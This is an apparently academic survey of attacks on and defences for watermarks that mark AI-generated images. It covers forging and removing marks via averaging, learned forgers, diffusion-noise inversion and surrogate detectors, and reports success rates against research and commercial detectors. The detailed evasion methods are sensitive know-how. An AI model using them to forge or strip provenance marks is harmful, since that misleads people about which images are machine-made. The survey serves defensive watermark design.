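Dong and colleagues tested four research watermarks on generated pictures and three collections of photographs. On average, 97% of forgeries passed, with a PSNR of 32.9 dB, but the threshold was loose enough to flag 5% of unmarked pictures. To limit false positives to one in a million, a detector would need 28 of HiDDeN's 30 bits to match (93%) and 41 of Stable Signature's 48 (85%). The average forgery exceeds both thresholds, with bit accuracies of about 99% for HiDDeN and 97% for Stable Signature. RivaGAN's forgeries have bit accuracies of 90% to 99%, on either side of the 94% needed for its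 32 bits.

Forged DWT-DCT marks matched only 85% to 89% of bits and would usually fail the stricter test, but so would genuine ones, which matched 82% to 85%. The forgeries matched more bits because the team had trained the model only on pictures whose marks decoded perfectly.

For Amazon's watermark, the team generated 5,000 pictures with the Titan image generator and forged the mark on 400 others. Amazon's detector accepted 99% to 100% of the forged images, depending on the collection, nearly always at its highest confidence level. Their PSNR was 32 to 33 dB, a change of about 6 grey levels. Forgeries made by averaging had a PSNR of 24 dB, and the detector accepted only 28% to 42% of them, at a lower confidence level.

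This is strong evidence, because the attack succeeded on a commercial system whose design the attackers didn't know. Amazon released an update on 28 March 2025, after the team reported the problem. Amazon said the update improves "watermark detection robustness" but gave no figures, so it is unclear how much harder forgery has become.

Forged watermarks can be more fragile than genuine ones. After noise was added to photographs, for example, RivaGAN's decoder read about 85% of the bits in genuine marks but only 75% in forged ones. Dong and colleagues found that this difference is not a reliable test for forgery, because a genuine picture that someone has already edited slightly looks much like a forged one.

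### Lifting the mark from one picture

Souček and colleagues, most of them at Meta, need only one marked picture and no knowledge of the watermark. They train a network to give each picture a score, *R*, that is higher for clean pictures than for pictures with faint artificial patterns. A computer generates the training patterns as random waves, lines and noise, so the training uses no real watermarks. For a clean picture *x*⁺ and its altered copy *x*⁻, the training minimises

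−log *σ*(*R*(*x*⁺) − *R*(*x*⁻)),

where *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the clean picture scores much higher than its copy.

At first, following the gradient of *R* added checkerboard patterns instead of removing the watermark. The team therefore also trained the network to score original pictures above copies altered to raise its score. An attacker can then gradually remove the watermark from a picture by changing it in small steps that raise *R*. To forge the watermark, the attacker subtracts the cleaned picture from the marked one and adds the difference, which is an estimate of the watermark, to any other picture.

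The table compares bit accuracy after 50 and 500 steps with the share of bits that would have to match for a false positive rate of one in a million. Video Seal has two thresholds because it has 96-bit and 256-bit versions.

| Watermark | Bits needed | Forged, 50 steps | Forged, 500 steps | Still readable after removal, 50 steps | Still readable after removal, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
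| CIN | 94% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| MBRS | 65% | 75% | 83% | 83% | 64% |
| TrustMark | 74% | 56% | 61% | 95% | 60% |
| Video Seal | 65% or 75% | 75% | 83% | 85% | 49% |
| Average PSNR | | 39.3 dB | 31.3 dB | 38.8 dB | 31.2 dB |

After 50 steps (about six seconds), the extracted pattern can already forge the CIN and MBRS watermarks, but all four source pictures would still be detected as watermarked. Forgery can therefore be easier than removal, because a forger needs only part of the pattern, while someone removing the watermark has to leave too little of it to detect. After 500 steps, the average picture falls below the detection threshold for every watermark, though only just for MBRS. By then the attack may also have blurred water, grass and trees.

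For comparison, removing watermarks with a diffusion model lowered bit accuracy to between 56% and 86%, but it also reduced image quality to about 25 dB and added details that weren't in the original. An ordinary autoencoder removed almost none of the watermark.

Someone with the provider's embedder can do even better by extracting the watermark from a plain grey picture, as Tarhini and colleagues did with Watermark Anything. This gave almost the same bit accuracies as the 500-step forgery at 52.9 dB, except on TrustMark, where it reached 54%. An attacker without the embedder could ask an image generator for a plain grey picture instead. Gowal and colleagues note that a provider can prevent this by leaving nearly uniform pictures unmarked.

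TrustMark resists forgery, probably because its embedder and decoder both depend heavily on the picture's content. Video Seal's embedder also adapts the mark to each picture, which is why averaging fails, but its decoder depends little on the picture and detects a mark made for a different one.

### Copying a diffusion model's starting noise

In Tree-Ring and similar systems, the provider puts the watermark in the random noise from which a diffusion model generates a picture, rather than in the finished picture, so it influences the whole composition. To detect the mark, the provider runs the model backwards from the picture to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern there. WMCopier could not forge this kind of mark. At thresholds that flag 5% of unmarked pictures, 3% to 6% of its Tree-Ring forgeries were detected as watermarked, which is no better than chance. Dong and colleagues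 therefore suggest such watermarks as a possible defence, but other attacks forge them easily.

*CSGuard* (2026) describes an attack called reprompting. The attacker runs a publicly available diffusion model backwards on a watermarked picture to estimate its starting noise, then generates a new picture from that noise with a different prompt. The new picture shows whatever the attacker asked for and carries the original user's watermark.

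An attacker can watermark an existing photograph by altering it until running a diffusion model backwards on it gives nearly the same noise as for a watermarked picture. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) showed that the attacker's model can be unrelated to the provider's, with a different architecture and a different way of compressing pictures.

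Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image*, do without the diffusion model. Many pictures lead back to the same starting noise, because the provider doesn't know the prompt and runs the model backwards with an empty one. A forged picture therefore only has to land somewhere in the region that leads back to the marked noise. The attacker uses an image encoder *E*, the part of the generator that compresses pictures, and looks for the change *δ* to a photograph *x* that minimises

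‖*E*(*x* + *δ*) − *E*(*x*ᵥ)‖ + *λ*‖*δ*‖,

where *x*ᵥ is a single marked picture. The two pictures look nothing alike, but their compressed forms are close enough to give similar starting noise.

At 33 to 34 dB, the attack forged the Tree-Ring watermark on about 80% of pictures and three related watermarks, RingID, WIND and Gaussian Shading, on 97% to 100%. With larger changes, at about 29 dB, the success rate for Tree-Ring rose to between 91% and 94%. Jain and colleagues counted a forgery as successful if its p-value was below 0.05, which is a lenient test, except for Gaussian Shading, where they required a false positive rate of one in a million. The Gaussian Shading result is therefore the most convincing. The encoder came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the targets were versions 1.4 and 2.0, so this is a much milder test of transfer than Müller's.

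Removal was harder, and at 33 to 34 dB it worked on only about 12% of Gaussian Shading pictures. Jain and colleagues suggest that a mark spread over the whole starting noise leaves a stronger signal in the picture, which makes the mark hard to erase completely but easy to copy in part. If so, making this kind of watermark more resistant to removal could make it easier to forge.

Keeping the generator private may still help a little. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) argues that every forgery of this kind has at least a minimum level of distortion because the attacker's model differs from the provider's. The high success rates suggest that current detectors accept forgeries despite this distortion.

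### Watermarks tied to the picture

All these attacks copy a mark from one picture to another, so one defence is to make each mark valid only for its own picture. Gowal and colleagues train SynthID with extra penalties that make a mark taken from one picture unlikely to work on another. Souček and colleagues recommend training the decoder to reject marks copied from other pictures, which would address the weakness they found in Video Seal.

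CHORD, a watermark for generators that build a picture piece by piece, varies its rule with the pieces already generated. *CHORD* (2026) reports an attack that tried to learn a watermark's rule from 500 marked pictures. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector accepted 96.3% of forgeries of an earlier watermark and 2.0% of CHORD forgeries. The protection made detection somewhat less reliable, as the detector found 97% of genuine CHORD marks and 100% of the older ones.

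Tying the mark to the picture's content can also stop attacks that use only one picture. In *Beyond Detection* (2026), a starting-noise forgery reproduced 99.7% of the bits of Gaussian Shading, but only 49.6%, about what chance would give, when the watermark depended on the picture. *SemBind* uses a network that gives nearly the same code to prompts with the same meaning and unrelated codes to other prompts. It combines this code with the mark in the starting noise, so reprompting produces a picture whose content doesn't match its mark.

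A watermark tied to an image's content must tolerate small changes, because a genuinely marked picture must still pass after a crop or a filter. An attacker can exploit this by starting from a marked picture that resembles the target. If the provider's generator also edits uploaded photographs, the attacker can upload the real photograph, ask for a trivial change, and receive a nearly identical picture with a genuine mark. A politician could use that copy to dismiss the real photograph as AI-generated. Tying the mark to content also doesn't stop an attacker who has the detector's weights, because they can follow the gradient to a mark the detector accepts for that particular picture.

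A provider has to choose this defence early, because pictures already in circulation keep their old marks.

### Changing the payload

Averaging and WMCopier both work best when every marked picture carries the same pattern. When Yang and colleagues repeated their removal attack with a mix of pictures carrying three different Tree-Ring patterns, the chance that the detector scored an attacked picture above an unmarked one rose from under 20% to over 70%. They call using several patterns a mitigation rather than a solution.

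Dong and colleagues propose choosing each picture's payload at random from a pool, with a detector that accepts any payload in it. This reduces accuracy only slightly. For 100-bit payloads at a false positive rate of one in a million, a pool of 100 raises the threshold from 74 matching bits to 78. When WMCopier had 5,000 marked pictures, 79% to 97% of its forgeries passed against a pool of 10 payloads, and 73% to 78% passed against a pool of 100. With 20,000 pictures, which the team says might cost about $800, at least 93% passed against the pool of 100. The team concludes that a pool mainly makes the attack more expensive.

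The pool of 100 may work much better than that. In the test with 20,000 pictures, the forgeries matched about 72% of the bits. If a decoder reads 32 random bits from an unmarked picture, the closest of 100 random payloads will also match about 72% of them on average. If Dong and colleagues compared each forgery with the closest payload but kept a threshold meant for a single one, about 92% of unmarked pictures would have passed too. They don't say which watermark they used here, so this is only a suspicion. With 10 payloads, the forgeries matched 76% to 84% of the bits, well above the 64% expected by chance, so a small pool clearly allows forgery.

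A varying payload doesn't stop an attacker who copies the whole mark, including its payload, from one picture. *Reject and Report* (2026) makes the same point about random keys. It proposes Tripwire-WM, which records the picture's meaning alongside the watermark instead of tying the watermark to that meaning. The detector can then report a mark copied from a single picture as a forgery.

A generator can also help attackers if it makes the same picture twice with different payloads, because the difference between the two copies exposes the watermark pattern. Gowal and colleagues therefore recommend that the same prompt and random seed always produce exactly the same marked picture.

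### Checking against a database

Gowal and colleagues suggest that a provider could also store a fingerprint of every picture it generates. A fingerprint is a short list of numbers that stays similar when someone edits the picture. A picture would then count as the provider's only if it carries the right payload and matches a stored fingerprint. The two checks tend to fail in different ways, as watermark detectors more often miss pictures the provider generated, while fingerprint searches more often match the wrong ones.

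Checking an image against the provider's stored fingerprints stops every attack in this section that puts a mark on an unrelated picture, because the provider has no record of that picture. It would also stop a forgery made with the detector's weights, unless the attacker also makes the fingerprint match. It doesn't stop an attacker who uses the provider's own tool to edit a real photograph, because the provider then stores a fingerprint of the result. An attacker could also take a picture the provider generated and change a small but important detail, such as the text on a sign, without altering the fingerprint much.

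*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* assumes that a large provider can't feasibly store the original generative features of every picture. Short fingerprints need less space. SynthID had marked over ten billion images and video frames by 2025, and at one kilobyte each, ten billion fingerprints would take up 10 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. False matches are a bigger problem, because they increase as the database grows. Keeping the chance of a false match below 1% among ten billion fingerprints requires a chance below one in a trillion for each comparison.

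A provider could avoid most of this by giving every picture its own number as a payload. The detector would read the number, look up its record and compare the submitted picture with the original, so the size of the database would no longer matter. A copied mark would lead to the record of the picture it came from, and perhaps to the account that generated it. SynthID-O's 136 bits leave ample room for such a number and for extra bits to correct reading errors.

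The privacy risk is harder to avoid. The provider has to keep a fingerprint of every picture its users generate, including those they never publish, and a fingerprint that can be used to recognise a picture reveals something about its content. Deleting fingerprints after a fixed period, as Gowal and colleagues expect providers to do, limits this risk. However, for older pictures the provider must then either trust the watermark alone, which makes forgery possible again, or stop confirming genuine ones.

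Relying on a database also removes much of the benefit of a published detector. A newspaper could still look for the mark on its own computer, but to rule out a forgery it would have to send the picture, or at least its fingerprint, to the company whose model may have made it. Publishing the fingerprints would avoid this, but would expose information about users' private pictures and show forgers which records to imitate. If people download a generator and run it themselves, there is no database to check because the developer never sees the pictures.

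## How attacks on a public detector carry over to a private one

A provider can build two detectors for the same watermark, release the weaker one publicly, and keep the stronger one private for disputes. Someone with the public detector's weights can alter an image to fool that detector, but the altered image may not fool the private one. This arrangement is more useful when fewer attacks carry over to the private detector.

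### A weaker detector for everyone

In a 2025 conference paper, *Evaluating the security of public surrogate watermark detectors*, Chloé Imadache, Eva Giboulot and Teddy Furon examined a proposal to give the public a substitute detector that is less accurate than the real one. The provider keeps the real detector private and uses it only in important or abnormal cases. *Projet COMPROMIS Lot 3* (Rosenberger, Bas and colleagues, 2026), a French research project report that Furon co-wrote, summarises the paper and describes the substitute as a product of distillation, which means training one network to reproduce another's outputs.

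Imadache and colleagues made a wide range of adversarial images against the substitute and ran the private detector on them to measure how well the attacks transfer. They used this measure to compare the security of different designs for the public detector. Rosenberger and colleagues report neither the transfer rates nor which design did best, so readers have to judge the size of the risk from other studies.

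The private detector also helps only if someone requests a check. A person whose genuine photograph carries a forged watermark has a strong reason to request one. When a newspaper tests a picture whose watermark has been removed, it gets the same negative result as for nearly every genuine photograph, so it has no reason to request a second check. The two-detector design therefore probably works better against forgery than against removal.

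### Two linear detectors

A linear example shows how the similarity of the two detectors affects the cost of an attack. Suppose the public detector scores a picture as *u* · *x* and the private one as *v* · *x*, where *u* and *v* both have length 1. Their cosine is

*r* = *u* · *v*,

which is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

A marked picture has a private score 6 above the threshold. An attacker who knows *v* can remove the watermark with a change of length 6. An attacker who knows only *u* moves the picture a distance *d* against *u*, which lowers the private score by *d*(*u* · *v*) = *dr*. The attacker therefore has to move 6/*r* instead of 6, which lowers the PSNR by

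20 · log₁₀(1/*r*) decibels.

In the earlier example of a 512 × 512 picture, an attacker who knew the detector's direction removed the watermark at 54 dB. If a margin of 6 corresponds to the same distance in that picture, an attack using the public detector's direction gives these results.

| Cosine *r* | Length of the change | Loss of PSNR | PSNR of the finished removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 dB | 54 dB |
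| 0.9 | 6.7 | 1 dB | 53 dB |
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 dB | 48 dB |
| 0.1 | 60 | 20 dB | 34 dB |
| 0.02 | 300 | 34 dB | 20 dB |

If the public and private detectors' directions have a cosine of 0.5, the attacker needs a change only 6 dB larger than if the directions were identical, and the change is still invisible. At a cosine of 0.1, the picture changes by about 5 grey levels on average, which people may notice in smooth areas. Two directions chosen at random for a picture of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.002, so the attacker would have to change each pixel by about 256 levels, more than the whole range from black to white.

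This attacker has no better direction to use than *u*. The private direction is a mixture of *u* and a perpendicular direction about which the public detector reveals nothing, and a random guess at that perpendicular direction would almost certainly miss it. The same calculation applies to forgery. If an unmarked picture scores *m*′ below the private threshold, the attacker has to move it *m*′/*r* along *u*.

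A large change to the picture can reveal the attack because the public score falls by the full length of the change. At *r* = 0.1, it drops by 60. If unmarked pictures have public scores within a few units of each other, the attacked picture scores far below all of them, and a provider could test for that.

An attacker who stops as soon as the public detector gives a negative result changes the image much less. Suppose the public score starts 4 above its threshold and *r* is 0.5. Lowering the public score to its threshold then lowers the private score by only 2, from 6 to 4 above its own threshold, so the private detector still finds the watermark. When the public margin is smaller than the private one, this minimal attack never evades the private detector, even if the two directions are identical. A provider that tests transfer only with minimal attacks would therefore get a reassuring result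 for almost any pair of detectors. The test has to let the attacker continue until the image looks bad.

The attacker already has a direction and may only lack the distance to move along it, so a binary search needs just six queries to the private detector to find the right distance between 6 and 300 to within about 10%. The attacker could get six results through a dispute procedure that anyone can trigger, even if each took a week.

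### Where neural networks depart from the linear case

A network's gradient changes from picture to picture, so *r* does too, and its average can be misleading. Suppose *r* is 0.9 for half of the pictures and 0.1 for the rest. An attacker who relies on the average of 0.5 would choose a move of 12, which easily removes the mark from the first half but barely affects the rest. An attacker who has to clean one particular picture may therefore fail, but one who needs any convincing fake can generate several and use one that passes.

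The linear approximation also holds only close to the original picture. An attack that has to move the picture ten times the minimum distance leaves that region, and the public score may level off instead of falling steadily. Recomputing the gradient at every step may lead the attacker towards features that both detectors use, or towards a quirk of the public one. The formula therefore shows roughly how the required distance depends on the similarity between the detectors, but it can't predict a transfer rate for real ones.

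An attacker can also change the features that a public network computes, instead of targeting the public detector's score. Kinakh and colleagues bypassed a keyed detector this way. If the public and private detectors share their early layers, an attack on those layers could work even when the final scores have little in common.

### Why detectors of one watermark tend to be similar

Two detectors can't be arbitrarily different if both respond well to the same mark. Suppose the embedder adds a fixed pattern, and call *a* and *b* the cosines of the public and private directions with that pattern. A detector with a cosine of 1 responds to the whole strength of the pattern, and one with a cosine of 0.5 responds to half. By the geometry of angles, the cosine between the two detectors is at least

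*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If both detectors respond to 99% of the pattern's strength, *r* is at least 0.96. If both respond to 90%, *r* is at least 0.62, and the attacker loses at most 4 dB. If the private detector responds to 90% but the public one to only 50%, *r* can be as low as 0.07, and the attacker can lose up to 23 dB.

This is the best argument for making the public detector weaker, but it applies only if the detector is weaker because it relies on a different part of the mark. A provider could instead make the public detector less accurate by raising the threshold or adding random errors to the private detector's score, but *r* would then stay at 1. Low values of *r* are possible, but a designer would have to push the two directions apart on purpose.

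Training the public and private detectors separately may not prevent attacks on the public one from working on the private one. If the detectors are linear, the direction that best separates marked from unmarked images depends only on the watermark pattern and the statistics of the images, so two teams working independently would both arrive at it, given enough data. Neural networks can solve the same task in many ways, so separately trained ones will differ, but they can still have a lot in common. Hu and colleagues relied on this similarity when they attacked detectors using surrogates they had trained themselves.

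Distillation brings the detectors closer still. For linear detectors, the usual training objective is the average of

((*u* − *v*) · *x*)²

over the training pictures. It penalises a difference between *u* and *v* only in the directions in which those pictures vary. Photographs vary a great deal in broad shading and little in fine texture, so a substitute might reproduce the private scores while responding quite differently to fine texture.

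Training a distilled detector on noisy copies removes its freedom to use a different direction from the private detector's. If the noise has a standard deviation of *σ* at every pixel and both directions have length 1, the noise adds 2*σ*²(1 − *r*) to the objective, where *r* is the cosine similarity between the directions. This term is smallest when *r* is 1, which means the directions are the same. The noise that makes a distilled detector more dependable would therefore also push its direction towards the private detector's.

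### IMATAG's public detector

The watermarking company IMATAG has released a system close to the proposed design, which it described in a post on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (IMATAG, 2024). IMATAG altered the image generator SDXL Turbo so that every image it produces carries a demonstration watermark. On the altered model's page, IMATAG withholds the full detector's weights "for security reasons" and instead offers a script that checks images through an online service. But anyone can download a substitute, *stable-signature-bzh-detector-resnet18*, a small standard network trained for this one watermark.

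The full detector turns a picture into a long list of numbers and measures how closely the list's direction matches a secret vector generated from a key. The substitute recognises only the demonstration watermark and returns a single score, so it can't make this comparison for an arbitrary key.

IMATAG trained the substitute detector to reproduce the full detector's output on marked pictures, as in ordinary distillation, but only to answer that there was no watermark on unmarked ones. IMATAG chose this mixture to limit how much the substitute reveals about the full detector.

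The mixture may protect better against forgery than against removal. The substitute copied the full detector's output, and perhaps some of its slope, only on marked pictures. Someone removing a watermark starts from a marked picture, while a forger starts from an unmarked one. This is only a guess based on the training method, because IMATAG reports no transfer test.

The substitute is also less precise. The full detector can use a formula to calculate how likely an unmarked picture is to score as high as the one submitted, and IMATAG compares systems at error rates as low as one in a trillion. With the substitute, IMATAG compares each picture's score with the scores of a million ordinary photographs, which can't establish an error rate much below one in a million. IMATAG describes the substitute as suitable for detecting most marked pictures with "moderate confidence and robustness".

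The company says its demonstration watermark is insecure because the embedder is public and the key never changes. It doesn't offer its full detector to settle disputed results for that watermark. It claims only that a detector for one key doesn't weaken watermarks made with other keys.

That is plausible if the substitute reveals only the demonstration key's direction. But the full detector can use the same network with every key, and the substitute was trained on that network's output. If the substitute also learned some of the network's internal features, an attacker might get around the other keys as Kinakh and colleagues did. A single score per picture reveals much less about those features than the full list of numbers would, which is a reason to distil only the score.

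### Identical, related and unrelated encoders

The most systematic evidence on closeness comes from generators that build a picture out of tokens, each representing a small piece of it. A decoder turns the tokens into pixels. To watermark the picture, the provider splits the possible tokens into a green set and a red set, often with a secret key, and makes the generator favour green ones. The detector uses an encoder to recover the tokens from the pixels, then counts how many are green.

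Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, attacked several such watermarks using three kinds of encoder: identical ones, with the same weights as the detector's; related ones, usually the original encoder that the watermark's developers copied and fine-tuned for detection; and unrelated ones, from other generators.

To remove a watermark, the attack changes the pixels to move the image's encoding as far as possible from the original encoding. To forge one, it changes the pixels of an unmarked photograph to move its encoding towards that of a watermarked image. The attack doesn't need to know which tokens are green, and it may not change any pixel by more than 8 grey levels.

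These results are for IndexMark, a watermark that pairs similar tokens and labels one token in each pair green. The team tested 100 images in each setting, and the detector had a false positive rate of 1%.

| Attacker's encoder | Marked pictures still detected after removal | Unmarked pictures accepted after forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 62% | 10% |
| Related | 10% | 14% |
| Identical | 0% | 100% |

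A larger version of the same generator gave almost the same figures. Fine-tuning the detector's encoder didn't change it enough to prevent watermark removal, since an attacker with the original encoder still succeeded on 90% of the images. The same fine-tuning did stop most forgeries, however. A small mismatch between encoders hinders forgery much more than removal, probably because forgery has to produce particular tokens, while removal only needs enough tokens to change to anything else.

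In these tests the attacker could also query the private detector. The attack ran for 300 steps, checked its result against that detector every 10 steps, and kept the best version. Without those checks, attacks using related encoders left 39% of IndexMark pictures detectable, averaged over the two generators, instead of about 10%. Forgeries made without the checks, using either unrelated or related encoders, had a median p-value of about 0.5, no different from unmarked pictures. Most of the apparent forgeries in the first two rows of the table were therefore probably versions that succeeded by chance, which the attacker could identify only by querying the detector. This is good evidence for preventing attackers from querying a private detector, as well as keeping its weights secret.

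Müller and colleagues found that, across larger and smaller limits on the pixel change, identical encoders generally worked best, followed by related ones and then unrelated ones. They could forge a mark for every model they tested by allowing large enough changes, though some of the pictures were badly damaged. Similarly, in the linear case, any *r* above zero is enough for an attacker who doesn't care about damaging the picture.

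Attacks using unrelated encoders varied widely in how well they removed the watermark. Against the WMAR watermark on a generator called Anole, attacks using three unrelated encoders left 49%, 13% and 3% of the marks detectable, compared with 1% for the identical encoder. An attacker can try several encoders and use the most effective one, but a provider that tested only one unrelated encoder could have concluded that its detector was fairly safe or not safe at all, depending on which encoder it tested.

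Even with an identical copy of the encoder, at most 7% of forgeries succeeded in the same test on WMAR. Müller and colleagues suggest that the number of dimensions matters. IndexMark's encoder represents each token with 8 numbers and Anole's with 256, so a forger working on Anole has to get many more values right at once.

### When closeness isn't what matters

An attack usually removes a watermark better with an encoder identical to the detector's than with an unrelated one. Müller and colleagues found an exception with ClusterMark, which groups similar tokens into clusters and gives each cluster one colour. Their attack encoded the picture, replaced every token with its second-best match, and decoded the result, and it removed the mark better with an unrelated encoder. With the detector's own set of tokens, the second-best match usually belonged to the same cluster, so the count of green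 tokens hardly changed. An attack that used gradients to nudge the encoding worked better with the identical encoder, as usual, on the same watermark.

The other exception is BitMark, which biases individual bits instead of whole tokens. An attack that moved the encoding away from its starting point left 93% of the marks detectable even when it used the identical encoder. It left 97% detectable with related encoders and 88% with one unrelated encoder. BitMark marks so many bits that disturbing some of them at random makes little difference.

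But when the attacker had the identical encoder and also knew which bit patterns count as green under BitMark's default rule, the attack flipped the bits that mattered most, and the detection rate fell to zero at 46 dB. A secret rule would therefore protect BitMark against removal far more than a secret encoder does. The default rule is public, so a provider would have to choose another one and keep it secret.

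Forging BitMark was much easier. The detector accepted 59% of forgeries made with unrelated encoders, 99% with related ones and all with the identical encoder. When the attacker has a related encoder, BitMark is therefore more vulnerable to forgery and IndexMark to removal, so a provider has to measure separately how well each type of attack transfers.

An attacker can sometimes forge BitMark without any encoder. After averaging 5,000 marked pictures, Müller and colleagues saw regular peaks in the frequency spectrum and added similar peaks to photographs. They chose the strength and spacing of the peaks by testing 100 other pictures on the detector. At the gentlest setting, the detector accepted 72% of forgeries at 37.5 dB, and making them required no further queries. This kind of weakness is in the watermark itself, so any detector that responds to the same pattern will share it, even one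 built differently.

### Tree-Ring and the public autoencoder

A provider may make a good surrogate available without publishing a detector. Many image generators work on a compressed form of the picture, and developers often reuse the autoencoder from an earlier public model to do the compressing. Tree-Ring's detector also needs this autoencoder to compress a picture before estimating the starting noise.

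*A Crack in the Bark* (Lin and Juarez, 2025) used public autoencoders to attack the Tree-Ring watermark. The watermark leaves a recognisable trace in the autoencoder's compressed version of an image, so an attacker can train a surrogate detector on these compressed versions and use it to compute the changes that remove the watermark. At a false positive rate of 1%, the real detector found 96.8% of the watermarks before the attack and 4% after it.

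The attack also overshot, as the linear case predicts. Before the attack, a randomly chosen marked picture scored higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one 99.3% of the time. Afterwards it did so only 15% of the time, although 50% would have been enough to make the two kinds of picture indistinguishable. The attacked pictures therefore usually scored lower than pictures that had never been marked. A provider that checked only for high scores would miss them, but might notice them if it also checked for unusually low scores.

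Lin and Juarez used the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL and a third of a different size, since an attacker may not have the exact autoencoder a detector uses. Their work suggests that a provider shouldn't consider a detector private merely because part of it is unreleased. If the largest part is a public model, an attacker only has to approximate the rest.

### Keeping the two detectors apart

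Developers of a two-detector system therefore have to decide what the detectors may share. Gowal and colleagues' warning about sibling models applies here, since siblings tend to share an architecture, training images and much of their code, and one may begin as a copy of another. The IndexMark results show that fine-tuning such a copy may give little protection against watermark removal.

A private detector offers more protection if its architecture differs from the public one's, since Wu and Chandrasekaran found that attacks on HiDDeN surrogates mostly failed against other designs. However, their attackers had to guess the design and had no detector for the actual watermark. A public detector detects the same watermark as the private one, so attacks on it may transfer better than attacks on those surrogates did.

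Judging whether two detectors are independent also requires checking where their designs came from. IMATAG derived its watermark from HiDDeN, which Stable Signature also relies on. *Position* lists HiDDeN among the image detectors used by several watermarks for 3D scenes. Two companies that have never worked together may therefore have more similar detectors than they expect.

Separate training data may help less, because anyone with access to the generator can collect marked pictures. *DLOVE* (2024) fine-tuned one surrogate decoder on 1,500 marked pictures from three systems, HiDDeN, ReDMark and PIMoG. Attacks computed on it made the real decoders fail on 89%, 86% and 78% of pictures, respectively. Using a separate surrogate for each system worked better, which again suggests that attacks carry over better when the surrogate is more like the target. The watermarks were 10 bits long, and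 making a decoder misread the message may be easier than pushing a picture below a detection threshold. Even so, the attacker built an effective surrogate from the target system's marked pictures alone, so a provider can't secure the private detector just by training the public one on different photographs.

The public and private detectors are similar partly because they look for the same mark. An embedder could address this by adding two patterns with independent keys, one for each detector. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* describes a comparable approach for text, in which independent constructions for embedding and detection keep a public detector from revealing how to forge the watermark.

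One scheme covered in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) uses neural networks to embed and detect the watermark.

If both detectors must detect the same signal, the provider can train the public one on labels instead of the private detector's scores. Labels indicate which images carry the watermark, but not how strongly the private detector responds to each. The public detector will probably be less accurate as a result, but this matters less because it is meant to be the weaker one. It may still learn the same direction as the private detector, so the provider still has to attack the public detector and measure how the private one performs.

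Outsiders can't repeat that measurement without the private detector. *Position* describes the view that public detectors make research more transparent and easier to reproduce, and asks developers who release one for open evaluation to include adaptive attacks in their threat model. When a provider has both a public and a private detector, an adaptive attacker knows that the private one exists and deliberately overshoots the public one's threshold. The provider could let outside researchers submit a single batch of attacked images to the private detector under supervision, and return only the overall success rate so that the test doesn't become another source of queries.

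Replacing the public detector regularly could make matters worse, because attackers keep the old versions. Suppose each version has a cosine of *r* with the private detector and differs from it in its own independent way. An attacker who averages *k* versions gets a direction whose cosine with the private detector is

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²).

With *r* = 0.3, an attacker who has one version is at a 10 dB disadvantage to one who knows the private direction. Four versions raise the cosine to 0.53 and reduce the disadvantage to 5.5 dB, and ten raise it to 0.7 and reduce the disadvantage to 3 dB. A provider that distils a fresh public detector from the same private one every year therefore gives attackers a better estimate each time, though near-identical versions would reveal little more than the first.

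## Splitting the watermark between a public and a private key

Splitting the watermark into two independent signals makes attacks on a provider's public detector less likely to carry over to its private one. The embedder puts both signals in every picture, and the provider publishes the key to only one but uses both to settle disputes. An attacker guided by the public signal can erase or fake it but leaves the private one largely unchanged, so a large gap between the two detection results is evidence of tampering.

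### Publishing part of a key

The idea goes back to 1997, when Frank Hartung and Bernd Girod proposed a video watermark that the public could check. *First Summary Report on Asymmetric Watermarking* (Adelsbach, Barni and colleagues, 2005) explains the construction. The secret key is a random sequence of +1s and −1s, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, with one entry for each pixel. To embed a payload bit of 1, the embedder adds *αp*ᵢ to each pixel *i* in a large group, where *α* is a small number. To embed a 0, it subtracts *αp*ᵢ instead. The detector computes a linear score for each group, as in the earlier examples, and reads the bit from the score's sign.

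Hartung and Girod derived the public key from the secret key instead of using two separate signals. They kept each entry of the secret key with probability 1/*n* and otherwise replaced it with a random sign. The random signs hide which entries are genuine, but they also weaken detection. Suppose that *n* is 4 and that the full key detects the mark at 10 standard deviations above the noise. Using only the genuine quarter of the entries would give 5, but the public key gives only 2.5 because the other three-quarters of the terms add noise and no signal.

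Anyone with the public key can subtract its pattern from the video. Hachez and Quisquater point out in *Which directions for asymmetric watermarking?* that the public detector then finds nothing, although the private part is still there. The owner can publish a new key made from unused entries, but attackers can subtract that pattern too. They can also add the public pattern to a video that the owner never marked. Miller argues in *Is Asymmetric Watermarking Necessary or Sufficient?* that keeping the embedding key secret doesn't prevent removal, because the attacker needs to know only the detector.

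A split key therefore can't protect the public signal, but it is useful because part of the watermark survives an attack on that signal. In the example, an attacker can bring the full key's score to zero by subtracting the public pattern at four times the strength of the original mark. But the owner knows which entries were never published and can score those alone. The attacker's changes there were random, so that score hardly moves.

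When the public and private patterns overlap, removing the public one also weakens the private one. Adelsbach and colleagues describe a later design, by Kim and colleagues, in which the two patterns have a cosine similarity of about 0.88. An attacker who subtracts just enough of the public pattern to bring its score to zero also removes 77% of the private score.

Hachez and Quisquater also suggest giving each customer a different part of the key. A customer who removes the matching part of the watermark from a picture leaves the rest in place, and the missing part identifies that customer. Customers who pool their parts of the key can remove more of the mark.

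### Two scores and a test for imbalance

The fullest measurement of a split key concerns text, not images. In October 2026, Georgios Milis and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland tested one on the output of language models in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the tested watermark, a secret key and the three preceding tokens determine a random-looking number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate for the next token, and the model tends to choose candidates with a high *r*. The detector recomputes *r* for each token in a text and adds up the values of −log(1 − *r*). These values average 1 in unmarked text and more than 1 in marked text.

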